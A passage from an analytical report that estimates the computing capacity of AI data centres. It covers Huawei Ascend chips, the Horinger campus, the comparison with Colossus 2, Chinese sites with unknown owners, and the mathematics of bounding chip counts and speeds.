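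The 950PR on sale is slower than Huawei planned. Huawei's roadmap listed 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 128 GB of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* lists 1,560 trillion and up to 112 GB for the Atlas 350, the card that contains it. The table reduces the 8-bit and 16-bit speeds by the same proportion. The card draws 600 W, according to a Chinese report cited by TrendForce.

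Comparisons between Huawei and Nvidia also depend on numerical precision. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put the 950 at about one-seventh the speed of Nvidia's B300 in 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, a GB300 is about five times as fast as a 950DT.

### Manufacturing and memory limits

US export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's newest chips, has to print fine features in several passes on older machines. This costs more and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Chips made with SMIC's larger transistors therefore do less arithmetic per watt.

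The 910C partly avoided this limit. A teardown found computing dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, companies outside China packaged some of that memory with simple chips that the export rules allowed, and someone in China then desoldered the memory for use in Ascends.

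With the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, and it made the dies smaller. The 910C has two computing dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of good dies falls exponentially with area:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here Y is the share of dies without a defect, D is the number of defects per square millimeter and A is the area of the die. If half of the 400 mm² dies worked, only about 32% of 665 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. The 950 is slower than the 910C mainly because its dies are smaller. Per square millimeter of computing silicon, the 950 is about 10% faster.

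Memory limits which chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, made up of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be enough for only about 240,000 of these 1.5 million chips. The 910Cs use up a stockpile of foreign memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to ordinary low-power memory, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the computing dies to be high-bandwidth memory. Other sources call it high-bandwidth memory.

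The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second on the roadmap and 1.4 in the Atlas 350, compared with 4 for the 950DT and 3.35 for the H100. A site full of 950PRs could therefore be much worse at generating text than its H100e figure suggests.

### The CloudMatrix 384 compared with the GB200 NVL72

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks so that they work as one large server, much as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does with 72 GPUs in one rack.

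| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit speed | about 300 petaFLOP/s | 180 petaFLOP/s |
| Power | roughly 560 kW | 132 kW |
| Power per chip | about 1,460 W | 1,833 W |
| 16-bit operations per second per watt | 0.54 trillion | 1.36 trillion |

The Huawei system is 1.67 times as fast as the Nvidia rack but needs 4.2 times the power, so it uses about 2.5 times as much power for the same amount of arithmetic. SemiAnalysis also gets 2.5, using a power ratio of 4.1, while Tom's Hardware reported 2.3. Each Ascend chip uses about 80% as much power as a GPU in the Nvidia rack and does 31% as much arithmetic.

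Some of the extra power probably goes to the network. Nvidia's 72 GPUs are close enough to communicate over copper cables, but Huawei's racks need optical links, and connecting more chips takes more switches and optical modules, which draw power. These links do much to make the system competitive despite its weak chips, so Huawei could not easily omit them to save electricity.

Huawei's disadvantage in power efficiency is smaller for memory than for arithmetic. SemiAnalysis calculates that the CloudMatrix needs 1.9 times as much power as the Nvidia rack for each unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much for each unit of memory capacity.

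### Independent tests

Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis tested a 950PR directly for *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They describe a chip with 28 matrix cores, which Huawei calls cube cores, and 128 GB of memory. To check the layout, they ran a growing number of memory-reading tasks on the chip's smaller vector cores and timed the responses. The delay rose gradually from 134 to 182 nanoseconds with up to 56 tasks, then jumped to 391 nanoseconds with 64. This is the expected pattern for a chip with 56 vector cores, two for each matrix core, because any further tasks have to wait for a second round.

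They also found many versions of the 950PR and 950DT with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, though some may exist only for testing. Chip makers routinely sell partly defective chips as slower models. Huawei does this with both the computing dies and the memory, because only a fraction of either meets the target. Chips sold as the 950PR can therefore differ in speed, and a site's chips could be a fifth slower than the roadmap figure, as the Atlas 350 is.

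With no program running, the test chip drew 203 W, about a third of the Atlas 350's rated power. Meter readings are therefore as ambiguous for these chips as for the H100 server at Brookhaven.

Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly measured the 910C at about 60% of an H100's inference performance, while its specifications imply 76%. Software probably explains much of the shortfall. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. The software has evidently improved since. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2, which led the rankings of open-weight models in the summer of 2026, entirely on Ascend chips.

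### From cooling towers to 81,000 H100e

Huawei's Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. In satellite images, Cottier and Bye found far fewer cooling towers in the North zone than in the other two. AI servers often use more than ten times the industry-average power for the same space, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone probably holds ordinary servers and left it out of their estimate.

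That left four buildings with dense cooling equipment, two in the South zone and two in the West. The estimate from their cooling units was 286 MW of IT power, with the usual uncertainty of a factor of about 1.4.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in the data center database, then allows for empty racks by multiplying capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the surrounding Horinger New Area. This reduces 286 MW to about 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once all four buildings are running.

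Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that each building was in use. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves between the satellite's recordings of different colors. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs, and those three account for 170 MW of the power.

| Building | When it began operating | IT power in use | Speed added | H100e per MW |
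|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e | ≈450 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 H100e | ≈490 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 H100e | ≈480 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 H100e | ≈500 |

To identify the chips, Cottier and Bye matched these dates with Huawei's sales four months earlier. Building 1 got a mix of 910Cs and 910Bs, and the later buildings got only 910Cs. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs now in operation. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000.

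The number of chips is plausible given how many Huawei has sold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. The sales estimates have some support, because Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 Ascends produced in 2025 is almost the same as SemiAnalysis's 805,000.

The assumption that Building 2 will hold only 910Cs is weaker. Epoch AI itself estimates that half of the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 are 950PRs. If Building 2 held 950PRs like those in the Atlas 350, its 46 MW would run about 44,000 chips instead of 30,000, with a combined speed of about 17,000 H100e instead of 23,000.

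### Why the interval is so wide

Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, so the upper end is almost four times the lower end. The next table shows how the central estimate of 81,000 changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. The range for occupancy is only illustrative.

| Input | Change | Speed of the site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power estimated from cooling | 1.54 times lower or higher | 53,000–125,000 |
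| Rack occupancy | 50% to 100% | 53,000–107,000 |
| Building 5 | empty | 41,000 |
| IT watts per 910C | 1,660 to 1,370 | 76,000–92,000 |
| Speed of a 910C | 0.79 H100e | 84,000 |
| Chips in Building 1 | all 910Cs | 83,000 |

The estimated power and the share of it in use matter most. Epoch AI's power estimates are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.54 in 90% of cases if the errors are lognormal. This error alone accounts for about 40% of the variance implied by the published interval. The other inputs would together have to add a factor of about 1.7 to explain the rest.

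Occupancy is probably the largest of these. The 76% is an average for a whole development zone with many data centers, and Huawei's AI buildings could be much fuller or emptier. Cottier and Bye also expect the campus to serve a wide range of users, so some of the occupied racks may hold ordinary servers. Because occupancy cannot exceed 100%, it can lower the estimate by a larger factor than it can raise it. This may help explain why the interval extends a factor of 2.25 below the central estimate but only a factor of 1.74 above it.

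The chip mix hardly affects the estimate, provided the chips are Ascends from 2025 or earlier. For example, the November 2026 revision in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the site's power figure from 184 to 170 MW and added the 910Bs, which reduced the estimated speed from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e. Nearly all the reduction came from the lower power, because the average speed per megawatt fell by only about 2%.

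### The gap with Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceX's site in Memphis at 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW of IT power, which makes it about 14 times as fast as Horinger. The ratio splits into two parts:

1,112,000 / 81,000 ≈ (946 / 170) × (1,175 / 476) ≈ 5.6 × 2.5 ≈ 14

The first part is the ratio of the sites' power, and the second is the ratio of their H100e per megawatt. So more of the gap comes from power than from the chips, even though China has plentiful electricity. Both sites' figures were current in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW.

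The two power figures are not quite comparable, though. Horinger's 170 MW leaves out the empty racks, and its three operating buildings have a capacity of about 224 MW. Colossus 2 has only 4.2 times that capacity. The rest of the 14-fold gap comes from Horinger's empty racks, which contribute a factor of 1.3, and from the chips, which contribute the same factor of 2.5 as before. If Huawei filled the racks with 910Cs, the gap would shrink to about 10-fold without any new buildings.

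The factor of 2.5 is more reliable than the power ratio. It is close to the difference in performance per watt between the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack, although that comparison uses 16-bit speeds. Chip for chip, the Blackwells at Colossus 2 are about 3.3 times as fast as a 910C and need about 1.4 times as much IT power, which gives a similar factor. The total gap is much less certain. Even if the Colossus 2 figure is exact, the interval for Horinger allows a gap of anywhere from 8-fold to 31-fold.

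Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028. Colossus 2 should have 1,824,000 H100e on 1,531 MW a year earlier, or about 13 times as much computing power. The difference in electrical power would narrow to 4.4 times, while the difference in performance per watt would widen to 3.0 times, because the chips planned for Horinger's next building would lower its average performance per watt.

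### The planned building with Ascend 950DTs

Building 6, in the South zone, can reportedly support 100,000 accelerators, and Huawei plans to use Ascend 950 chips there. Epoch AI assumes these will be 950DTs and applies the same occupancy to get 75,600 chips. They would add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or about 274 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 for the chips now at Horinger.

On a logarithmic scale, the 950DT's lower speed accounts for about 70% of the drop and its higher power use for 30%. In Epoch AI's projection, each 950DT adds about 0.49 H100e, 32% less than the average of 0.72 for the chips already there. IT power per chip rises by 18%, from about 1,510 to 1,790 watts. If a 950DT needed no more power than the present chips, the new building would still provide only about 325 H100e per megawatt.

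There are good reasons to doubt the 1,790 W figure. It corresponds to a chip power of about 1,030 W, more than the 910C's, even though the 950DT has 40% less computing silicon. The Atlas 350 card, which uses the same type of computing die, needs only 600 W. At 1,790 W each, Building 6's 100,000 chips would need 179 MW, while the largest existing building, Building 5, has a capacity of about 109 MW. If Building 6 had the same capacity, each chip would get 1,090 W, and the building would provide about 460 H100e per megawatt.

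On the other hand, the 950DT's faster memory needs more power than the 950PR's. Huawei's next large system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, also gives each chip 2.5 times as much network bandwidth as the CloudMatrix does, over optical links. A third possibility is that the 135 MW is for a full building, while the 75,600 chips only partly fill it. Power would then be 1,350 W per chip, or about 375 H100e per megawatt.

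At 8-bit precision, a 950DT would be more efficient than the chips now at Horinger only if it needed less than about 1,050 W of IT power. That is possible, but its installed power would have to be close to that of the Atlas 350, despite its faster memory and network. The 950DT is therefore probably less efficient than the older chips, or at best about the same.

Newer chips usually do more computing per watt, but this depends on better manufacturing, which export controls have interrupted for Huawei. Many 910C dies came from TSMC, while the 950 relies mainly on SMIC. Newer Huawei chips still do more per watt at lower precision. At 4 bits, the 950DT does about 15% more per watt than the 910C, even if it draws 1,790 W, provided the 910C runs 4-bit work at its 8-bit speed.

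Before its November revision, Epoch AI projected that the Horinger campus would reach 168,000 H100e on 346 MW, about the same speed per megawatt as the existing buildings. When it added the 950DTs, the projected power rose by 1% and the speed fell by 16%.

The plan could still change before Building 6 opens. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that Huawei now plans to release its next chips several quarters earlier and has doubled the expected 4-bit speed of the Ascend 960PR. The 960 was due at the end of 2027, so it could now be available well before the building is ready in early 2028.

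Other sites may use the 950DT sooner. TechNode (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips, for inference only, at a site in Inner Mongolia that would eventually use about a gigawatt. The 160,000 chips would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Horinger today. They would need 286 MW at 1,790 W each, or 174 MW at 1,090 W each.

### Chinese sites with unknown owners

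At Horinger, Huawei owns both the buildings and the chips, so the analyst only has to determine which types of Ascend chip are installed. At many other Chinese sites, the owner of the chips is unknown. The Ulanqab campus belongs to VNET, a company that runs data centers for others, and Epoch AI labels ByteDance's ownership of the chips there as speculative. Epoch AI's estimate of 123,000 H100e for the campus assumes that all the chips are 910Cs.

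The next table shows how fast the same 221 MW would be with other chips found in China.

| Chip | H100e per chip | IT watts per chip | H100e per MW | Speed of 221 MW (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | ≈700–1,110 | ≈135–215 | ≈30,000–47,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | ≈0.26 | ≈930 | ≈280 | ≈62,000 |
| Nvidia A100 or A800 | 0.32 | 926 | 340 | 75,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | ≈1,370–1,660 | ≈460–560 | ≈101,000–123,000 |
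| Nvidia H100, H800 or H200 | 1.00 | 1,453 | 690 | 152,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 (smuggled) | 2.53 | 2,090 | 1,210 | 267,000 |

The H20 has the lowest figure because Nvidia reduced its speed to comply with export rules, but the other components in its server still need power. The card in TrendForce's report draws about 1.5 times as much power as an H20, which puts the H20 at about 400 W. Multiplying this by 1.74 gives 700 W of IT power. If the H20 sits in a server like the H100's, a better estimate is 1,110 W. The H20's fast memory makes it much more useful for inference than its 0.15 H100e suggests.

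The figure for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is a rough guess that assumes an installed chip needs about as much power as an A100, which has a similar speed. Other Chinese chips are even harder to estimate. Leiphone's *天数智芯天垓300实测对标H200，国产GPU接下来拼什么？* (2026) describes an event at which Iluvatar showed its Tiangai 300 matching an H200 in live tests. Iluvatar chose the tests, and results from a few applications do not establish the chip's rated speed or power.

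Large sites could plausibly use banned chips. Tom's Hardware reported on Chinese plans for 39 data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs, 80,500 of them at one site. All 115,000 would need about 167 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger uses, but would be about 40% faster. The article notes that Chinese operators seldom disclose their AI systems' specifications, and an owner of smuggled chips has even more reason to keep them secret.

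A gigawatt of IT power would provide about 490,000 H100e with 910Cs, compared with 1.2 million with GB200s, so the estimate depends on which chips the site runs. The owner's legal position can help a little in identifying them. Z.ai, for example, has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025 and cannot legally buy Nvidia chips, so its report of an all-domestic site is believable. A company without such restrictions could have bought H20s, H200s or Ascends, depending on the date.

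If China imported H200s on a large scale, an analyst could no longer assume that a new Chinese site with an unknown owner runs mostly domestic chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would need about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power.

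## Setting bounds on the number of chips and on their computing speed

A site with 100 MW of IT power and an unknown mix of Nvidia chips, anything from the A100 to the GB300, has between about 45,000 and 108,000 chips. Their combined speed is between about 34,000 and 121,000 H100e. The upper bound is 2.4 times the lower bound for the number of chips and 3.6 times for speed.

In this case, not knowing the mix therefore adds more uncertainty to the speed estimate than to the chip count. The same is not true of some common pairs of chips, including Nvidia's H100 and Amazon's Trainium2.

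### Deriving the two ranges

With sᵢ again standing for each chip type's share of the power, the number of chips and their combined speed are

N = P × (s₁/w₁ + s₂/w₂ + …)

F = P × (s₁f₁/w₁ + s₂f₂/w₂ + …)

The sum in each pair of brackets is a weighted average, which can't be higher than the highest value in it or lower than the lowest. Both totals therefore reach their extremes when all the power goes to a single type of chip. The site has the most chips if they all have the smallest w, and the highest speed if they all have the largest f/w. This gives

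highest N / lowest N = largest w / smallest w

highest F / lowest F = largest f/w / smallest f/w

P cancels out, so the two ratios are the same for a site of any size. The next table shows the totals for 100 MW of a single type of chip.

| Chip | IT watts per chip | Chips in 100 MW | Speed (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 926 | 108,000 | 34,000 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 | 69,000 | 69,000 |
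| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 | 45,000 | 114,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin, planning figure | ≈2,270 | 44,000 | 389,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin, maximum rack power | ≈3,590 | 28,000 | 246,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | ≈871 | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | ≈1,370–1,660 | 60,000–73,000 | 46,000–56,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (Atlas 350) | ≈1,040 | 96,000 | 38,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | ≈1,090–1,790 | 56,000–92,000 | 28,000–46,000 |

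Only the chips at the extremes affect the bounds. Evidence that a site holds no H100s would not change either range above, because the H100 falls between the other chips on both measures. Evidence that it holds no A100s would narrow the count to 45,000–69,000 and the speed to 69,000–121,000 H100e.

Adding Rubin widens both ranges, but how much depends on which power figure is right. At the maximum rack power, the count range becomes 28,000–108,000 (3.9-fold) and the speed range becomes 34,000–246,000 H100e (7.2-fold). At the lower planning figure, the count range is narrower, at 44,000–108,000 (2.5-fold), but the speed range is wider, at 34,000–389,000 H100e (11.4-fold).

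Nvidia's planning figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW site assumes efficient operation using its MaxLPS power-sharing software. The trade site Hashrate Index lists about 190 kW for a Rubin rack in the fixed MaxQ mode, or about 3,010 W per chip including other IT equipment. At that power per chip, 100 MW would run 33,000 chips with a combined speed of 294,000 H100e.

Whether Rubin belongs on the list depends on when the hall opened. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reported in November 2026 that Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. A hall that one of these companies opens this winter could hold Rubins, but one that was full in 2025 could not have opened with them.

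If a site holds only Ascend chips of the three models in the table, it has between 56,000 and 96,000 chips, with a total computing speed of 28,000 to 56,000 H100e. The upper bound is 1.7 times the lower bound for the number of chips and 2.0 times for computing speed, though the ratio for speed falls to about 1.6 if the 910C needs 1,660 W.

The same figures can be used to bound the power needed for a given computing speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, which many existing buildings could supply. At the table's figure for the H100, those chips would need 7.3 MW of IT power. The same computing speed would require 14.7 MW with A100s, 4.1 MW with GB200s and 1.3 to 2.0 MW with Rubins.

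### When the speed range is wider than the count range

Suppose that one chip needs p times as much IT power as another, with p greater than 1, and is r times as fast. The count range is then simply p. The higher-power chip does r/p times as much computing per watt, so if r is greater than p, the speed range is r/p. The speed range is wider than the count range only if r/p is greater than p, or

r > p²

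Performance per watt must rise by a larger factor than power per chip, so a chip that needs twice the power must be more than four times as fast.

If the higher-power chip is faster but r is less than p, the speed range is p/r, which is smaller than p, so the count range is wider. If the higher-power chip is slower, r is below 1 and p/r is greater than p, so the speed range is wider.

| Lower-power chip | Higher-power chip | Count range (p) | p² | Speed ratio (r) | Speed range | Wider range |
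|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | H100 | 1.57 | 2.46 | 3.17 | 2.02 | Speed |
| H100 | GB200 | 1.44 | 2.07 | 2.53 | 1.76 | Speed |
| H100 | GB300 | 1.52 | 2.32 | 2.53 | 1.66 | Speed |
| A100 | GB200 | 2.26 | 5.09 | 8.01 | 3.55 | Speed |
| GB200 | Rubin at maximum rack power | 1.72 | 2.95 | 3.50 | 2.04 | Speed |
| Trainium2 | H100 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 1.52 | 1.10 | Count |
| Trainium2 | GB200 | 2.40 | 5.76 | 3.85 | 1.60 | Count |

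The rule holds for all the Nvidia pairs in the table, though only narrowly for the H100 and GB300. It can fail for chips from different makers, because one company may build many small chips where another builds a few large ones. An H100 is 1.52 times as fast as a Trainium2 and needs 1.67 times the power. A 100 MW site could therefore hold 115,000 Trainium2s, with a total speed of 75,000 H100e, or 69,000 H100s, with a total speed of 69,000 H100e. An analyst who did not know which of these chips the site used would know its speed to within 10%, but the number of chips only roughly.

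Adding one chip to the list of candidates can change whether the chip count or the computing speed has the wider range. With H100s, GB200s and GB300s, the count range is 1.5-fold and the speed range is 1.8-fold. Adding Trainium2 widens the count range to 2.5-fold and leaves the speed range at 1.8-fold. The four-chip list would suit many buildings whose tenant is Anthropic.

The result also depends on using IT watts per chip. By TDP alone, a GB200 needs three times the power of an A100, so p² is 9, which exceeds the speed ratio of 8.01. The count range is then 3.0-fold and the speed range 2.7-fold, so the count range wrongly appears wider. Comparing the H100 with the GB200 by TDP produces the same error, with a count range of 1.7-fold and a speed range of 1.5-fold.

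The rest of the installation adds 526 W per A100 and 890 W per GB200, which lowers the ratio of GB200 power to A100 power from 3 to 2.26.

The range of possible computing speeds also depends on numerical precision. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as a GB200. At the maximum rack power, the range in the number of chips for that pair is still 1.72-fold, but the range in computing speed shrinks to 1.07-fold.

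For Huawei's chips, whether the count or the speed has the wider range depends on the disputed power of the Ascend 950DT. If it needs 1,790 W, it uses more power than a 910C (taken here at the 1,550 W implied by Horinger) and is slower, so the speed range (1.74-fold) is wider than the count range (1.15-fold). If it needs 1,090 W, it uses less power than the 910C, and the count range (1.42-fold) is wider than the speed range (1.06-fold).

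### Why the two maximums can't occur together

A site has the most chips, 108,000, when they are all A100s, and the highest computing speed, 121,000 H100e, when they are all GB200s. Multiplying 108,000 chips by the GB200's 2.53 H100e per chip gives 273,000 H100e, which is too high because 108,000 GB200s would need about 226 MW, more than the site has.

Multiplying the minimum number of chips by the minimum speed per chip is the same mistake. It gives 45,000 × 0.315, or about 14,000 H100e, when the actual minimum is 34,000. Together, the two errors widen the range from 3.6-fold to 19-fold.

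The possible sites can be plotted on a graph with the number of chips on the horizontal axis and computing speed on the vertical axis. A site filled with a single chip type is one point. A mixed site's chip count and speed are both averages of the single-type values, weighted by each type's share of the power, so every possible mix lies on a straight line between two of these points or inside the polygon they form. With only A100s and GB200s, the possible sites lie on a single line, and speed rises by about 1.44 H100e for each one-chip reduction in the total.

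Learning one of the totals can therefore greatly narrow the range for the other. Suppose the owner of the 100 MW site says that it holds 60,000 accelerators but doesn't name the type. If the site is full and holds only Nvidia chips from the A100 to the GB300, its speed must be between 86,000 and 103,000 H100e. The low end is a mix of 43,000 H100s and 17,000 GB300s, and the high end is a mix of 22,000 A100s and 38,000 GB200s. Knowing the number of chips cuts the speed range from 3.6-fold to 1.2-fold.

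### What "half A100s and half GB200s" means

A description of the mix as "half and half" is incomplete without saying half of what. These are the possible readings for 100 MW.

| Equal shares of | A100s | GB200s | All chips | Speed (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 54,000 | 24,000 | 78,000 | 77,000 |
| Number of chips | 33,000 | 33,000 | 66,000 | 94,000 |
| Computing speed | 84,000 | 11,000 | 95,000 | 53,000 |

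If the A100s and GB200s at a site draw equal total power, the site's performance per watt is the simple average of 340 H100e per megawatt for the A100 and 1,210 for the GB200. If the site has equal numbers of each chip, its performance per watt is their average speed divided by their average power. The GB200s then use 69% of the electricity, so the result is closer to their figure. If each type provides half the computing speed, the A100s use 78% of the electricity, so the result is much closer to theirs.

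Charts of total computing capacity show shares of computing speed, so treating a 50/50 split in such a chart as a split by number of chips would overstate this site's speed by 77%.

Whether the chips are split equally by power or by number matters much less when they have similar performance per watt. For a mix of H100s and Trainium2s, an equal split by power gives about 72,000 H100e, and an equal split by number gives 71,000.

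### Adding limits on the stock of each chip

The bounds so far assume that the owner could have filled the site with any one type. For a large site this may be impossible, because the owner has not bought that many or the maker has not produced them. If Sᵢ is the most chips of type i that could be at the site, the highest possible speed is the solution to this problem:

maximize n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + …

with n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … = P and each nᵢ between 0 and Sᵢ

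This is a linear program, which means that the quantity to maximize and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. It is simple enough to solve by hand. The maximum comes from giving power first to the chip with the highest f/w until its stock runs out, then to the next highest, and so on until the power is used up. If a mix uses less efficient chips while more efficient ones are unused, moving power to the more efficient chips raises the total.

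Allocating the site's power in the opposite order, from the lowest speed per watt (f/w) to the highest, gives the lowest total speed for a full site. Ordering the chips by power per chip (w) instead gives the bounds on their number, with the most chips when the smallest w goes first and the fewest when the largest does.

Consider an invented site with 1,000 MW of IT power and these limits.

| Chip | Most chips available | Power to run them all | H100e per MW |
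|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400,000 | 370 MW | 340 |
| H100 | 500,000 | 727 MW | 690 |
| GB200 | 300,000 | 627 MW | 1,210 |

The highest speed comes from installing all 300,000 GB200s, which provide 759,000 H100e. The remaining 373 MW can run about 257,000 H100s, for a total of 1,016,000 H100e. The lowest speed comes from installing all 400,000 A100s, which provide 126,000 H100e. The remaining 630 MW can run about 433,000 H100s, for a total of 559,000 H100e.

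Without stock limits, the range would have been 340,000 to 1,210,000 H100e. The limits narrow it from 3.6-fold to 1.8-fold. The same two mixes also give the bounds on the number of chips, 557,000 and 833,000. Without the limits, those bounds would have been 478,000 and 1,080,000.

The solution also shows which stock figures deserve more research. One more GB200 would replace 1.44 H100s in the fastest mix and raise the ceiling by about 1.1 H100e. An error of 100,000 in the GB200 limit therefore moves the ceiling by about 109,000 H100e, or 11%, while the same error in the A100 limit moves the floor by only about 32,000 H100e. Raising or lowering the H100 limit by 50,000 changes neither bound, because neither mix uses all the available H100s.

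If all the available chips together need less power than the site has, either the inputs are inconsistent or part of the site is empty. Here the chips could use 1,724 MW, which is enough to fill the site.

The analyst can add further evidence to the program as extra constraints. For example, if the owner announced a total of 700,000 chips, this site's speed would have to be between about 730,000 and 890,000 H100e. With an extra constraint, the analyst can no longer find the bounds by filling in order of f/w, and needs a general solver or some algebra.

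The number of chips sold seldom narrows the estimate for a site of ordinary size. Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, far more than the roughly 113,000 chips they place at Horinger. Sales start to matter for sites near a gigawatt. At 1,550 W each, about 645,000 910Cs would fit in 1,000 MW. Subtracting the 105,000 910Cs at Horinger and the roughly 162,000 that Epoch AI's estimate implies at Ulanqab leaves about 640,000 for every other site in China, so a gigawatt site using only 910Cs would have needed all of them.

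The limit for one site should exclude chips the owner installed elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips were at its Indiana campus at the end of 2025. That leaves about 700,000 for all of Amazon's other sites, enough to draw about 610 MW. A large Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, would hold about 305,000 of those chips if it has only Trainium2s, as at least one analyst believes.

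New chips are scarce at first, which lowers the upper bound that Rubin would otherwise set. 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. At this rate, Nvidia ships enough Rubins to fill a 100 MW site in less than a month. A gigawatt site would need 279,000 to 441,000 GPUs, which is four to six months of shipments to all customers. A 100 MW site finished this month could therefore be all Rubin, but an analyst would need strong evidence to believe the same of a gigawatt site.

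### Hard bounds and probability intervals

The ranges above are hard bounds, so the true value must lie within them if the list of chips, their specifications, the power and the stock limits are all correct. The bounds don't indicate which values within them are more likely. A 90% probability interval excludes possible values because they are unlikely, so it requires a judgment about how likely each mix of chips is.

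For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the median power estimate of 1,950 MW gives hard bounds of about 0.66 to 2.36 million H100e for Nvidia chips from the A100 to the GB300. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million is narrower, even though it also allows for errors in the power estimate. Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that OpenAI's chips resemble Nvidia's overall sales. If this assumption is wrong, the true value could fall outside the interval but still within the hard bounds.

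Even when an analyst has no evidence about the mix of chips, the probability interval depends on how the analyst represents that ignorance. Suppose an analyst knows only that a 100 MW site holds A100s and GB200s. If every split of the power is equally likely, the median speed is 77,000 H100e and the 90% interval is 38,000 to 117,000. If every split of the number of chips is equally likely, the median is 94,000 and the interval is 43,000 to 119,000. The evidence favors neither assumption, so reporting the hard bounds is more honest until sales or purchase records support a particular mix.

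Even hard bounds can be wrong if their inputs are wrong. For example, if only 80% of the power is certain to be in use, the lower bound for 100 MW drops from 34,000 to 27,000 H100e.

Power caps can push computing speed above the upper bound. With GB200s under the tightest power allocation in Nvidia's MaxLPS tests, 100 MW would support a rated speed of about 168,000 H100e, well above the bound of 121,000. A capped chip is best listed as if it were a separate type, so that the bound covers it, although this widens the range.

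A chip missing from the list is harder to allow for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests estimating an unknown chip's peak speed by comparing it with known chips or, for a more precise estimate, by removing its layers and scanning its circuits. Both methods require having the chip. An outsider without one can only add to the list a hypothetical chip with the best performance per watt that seems achievable.

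A probability range for power can also be combined with bounds on the chip mix. If there is an 80% chance that a site's power is between 71 and 140 MW, there is at least an 80% chance that its speed is between 24,000 and 169,000 H100e, whatever its mix of A100s, H100s, GB200s and GB300s. The top of this range is about seven times the bottom, which is probably much too wide, but the range requires no assumption about which mixes are likely.

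### Combining errors in the power and in the mix

Multiplying the worst power error by the worst mix error treats them as if they always occurred together. If they are independent, one will often be small when the other is large, or they will partly cancel. Both errors multiply the result, so it is convenient to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

ln F = ln P + ln (performance per watt)

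Let an error factor of k mean a 90% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by k and the estimate multiplied by k. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the combined factor is

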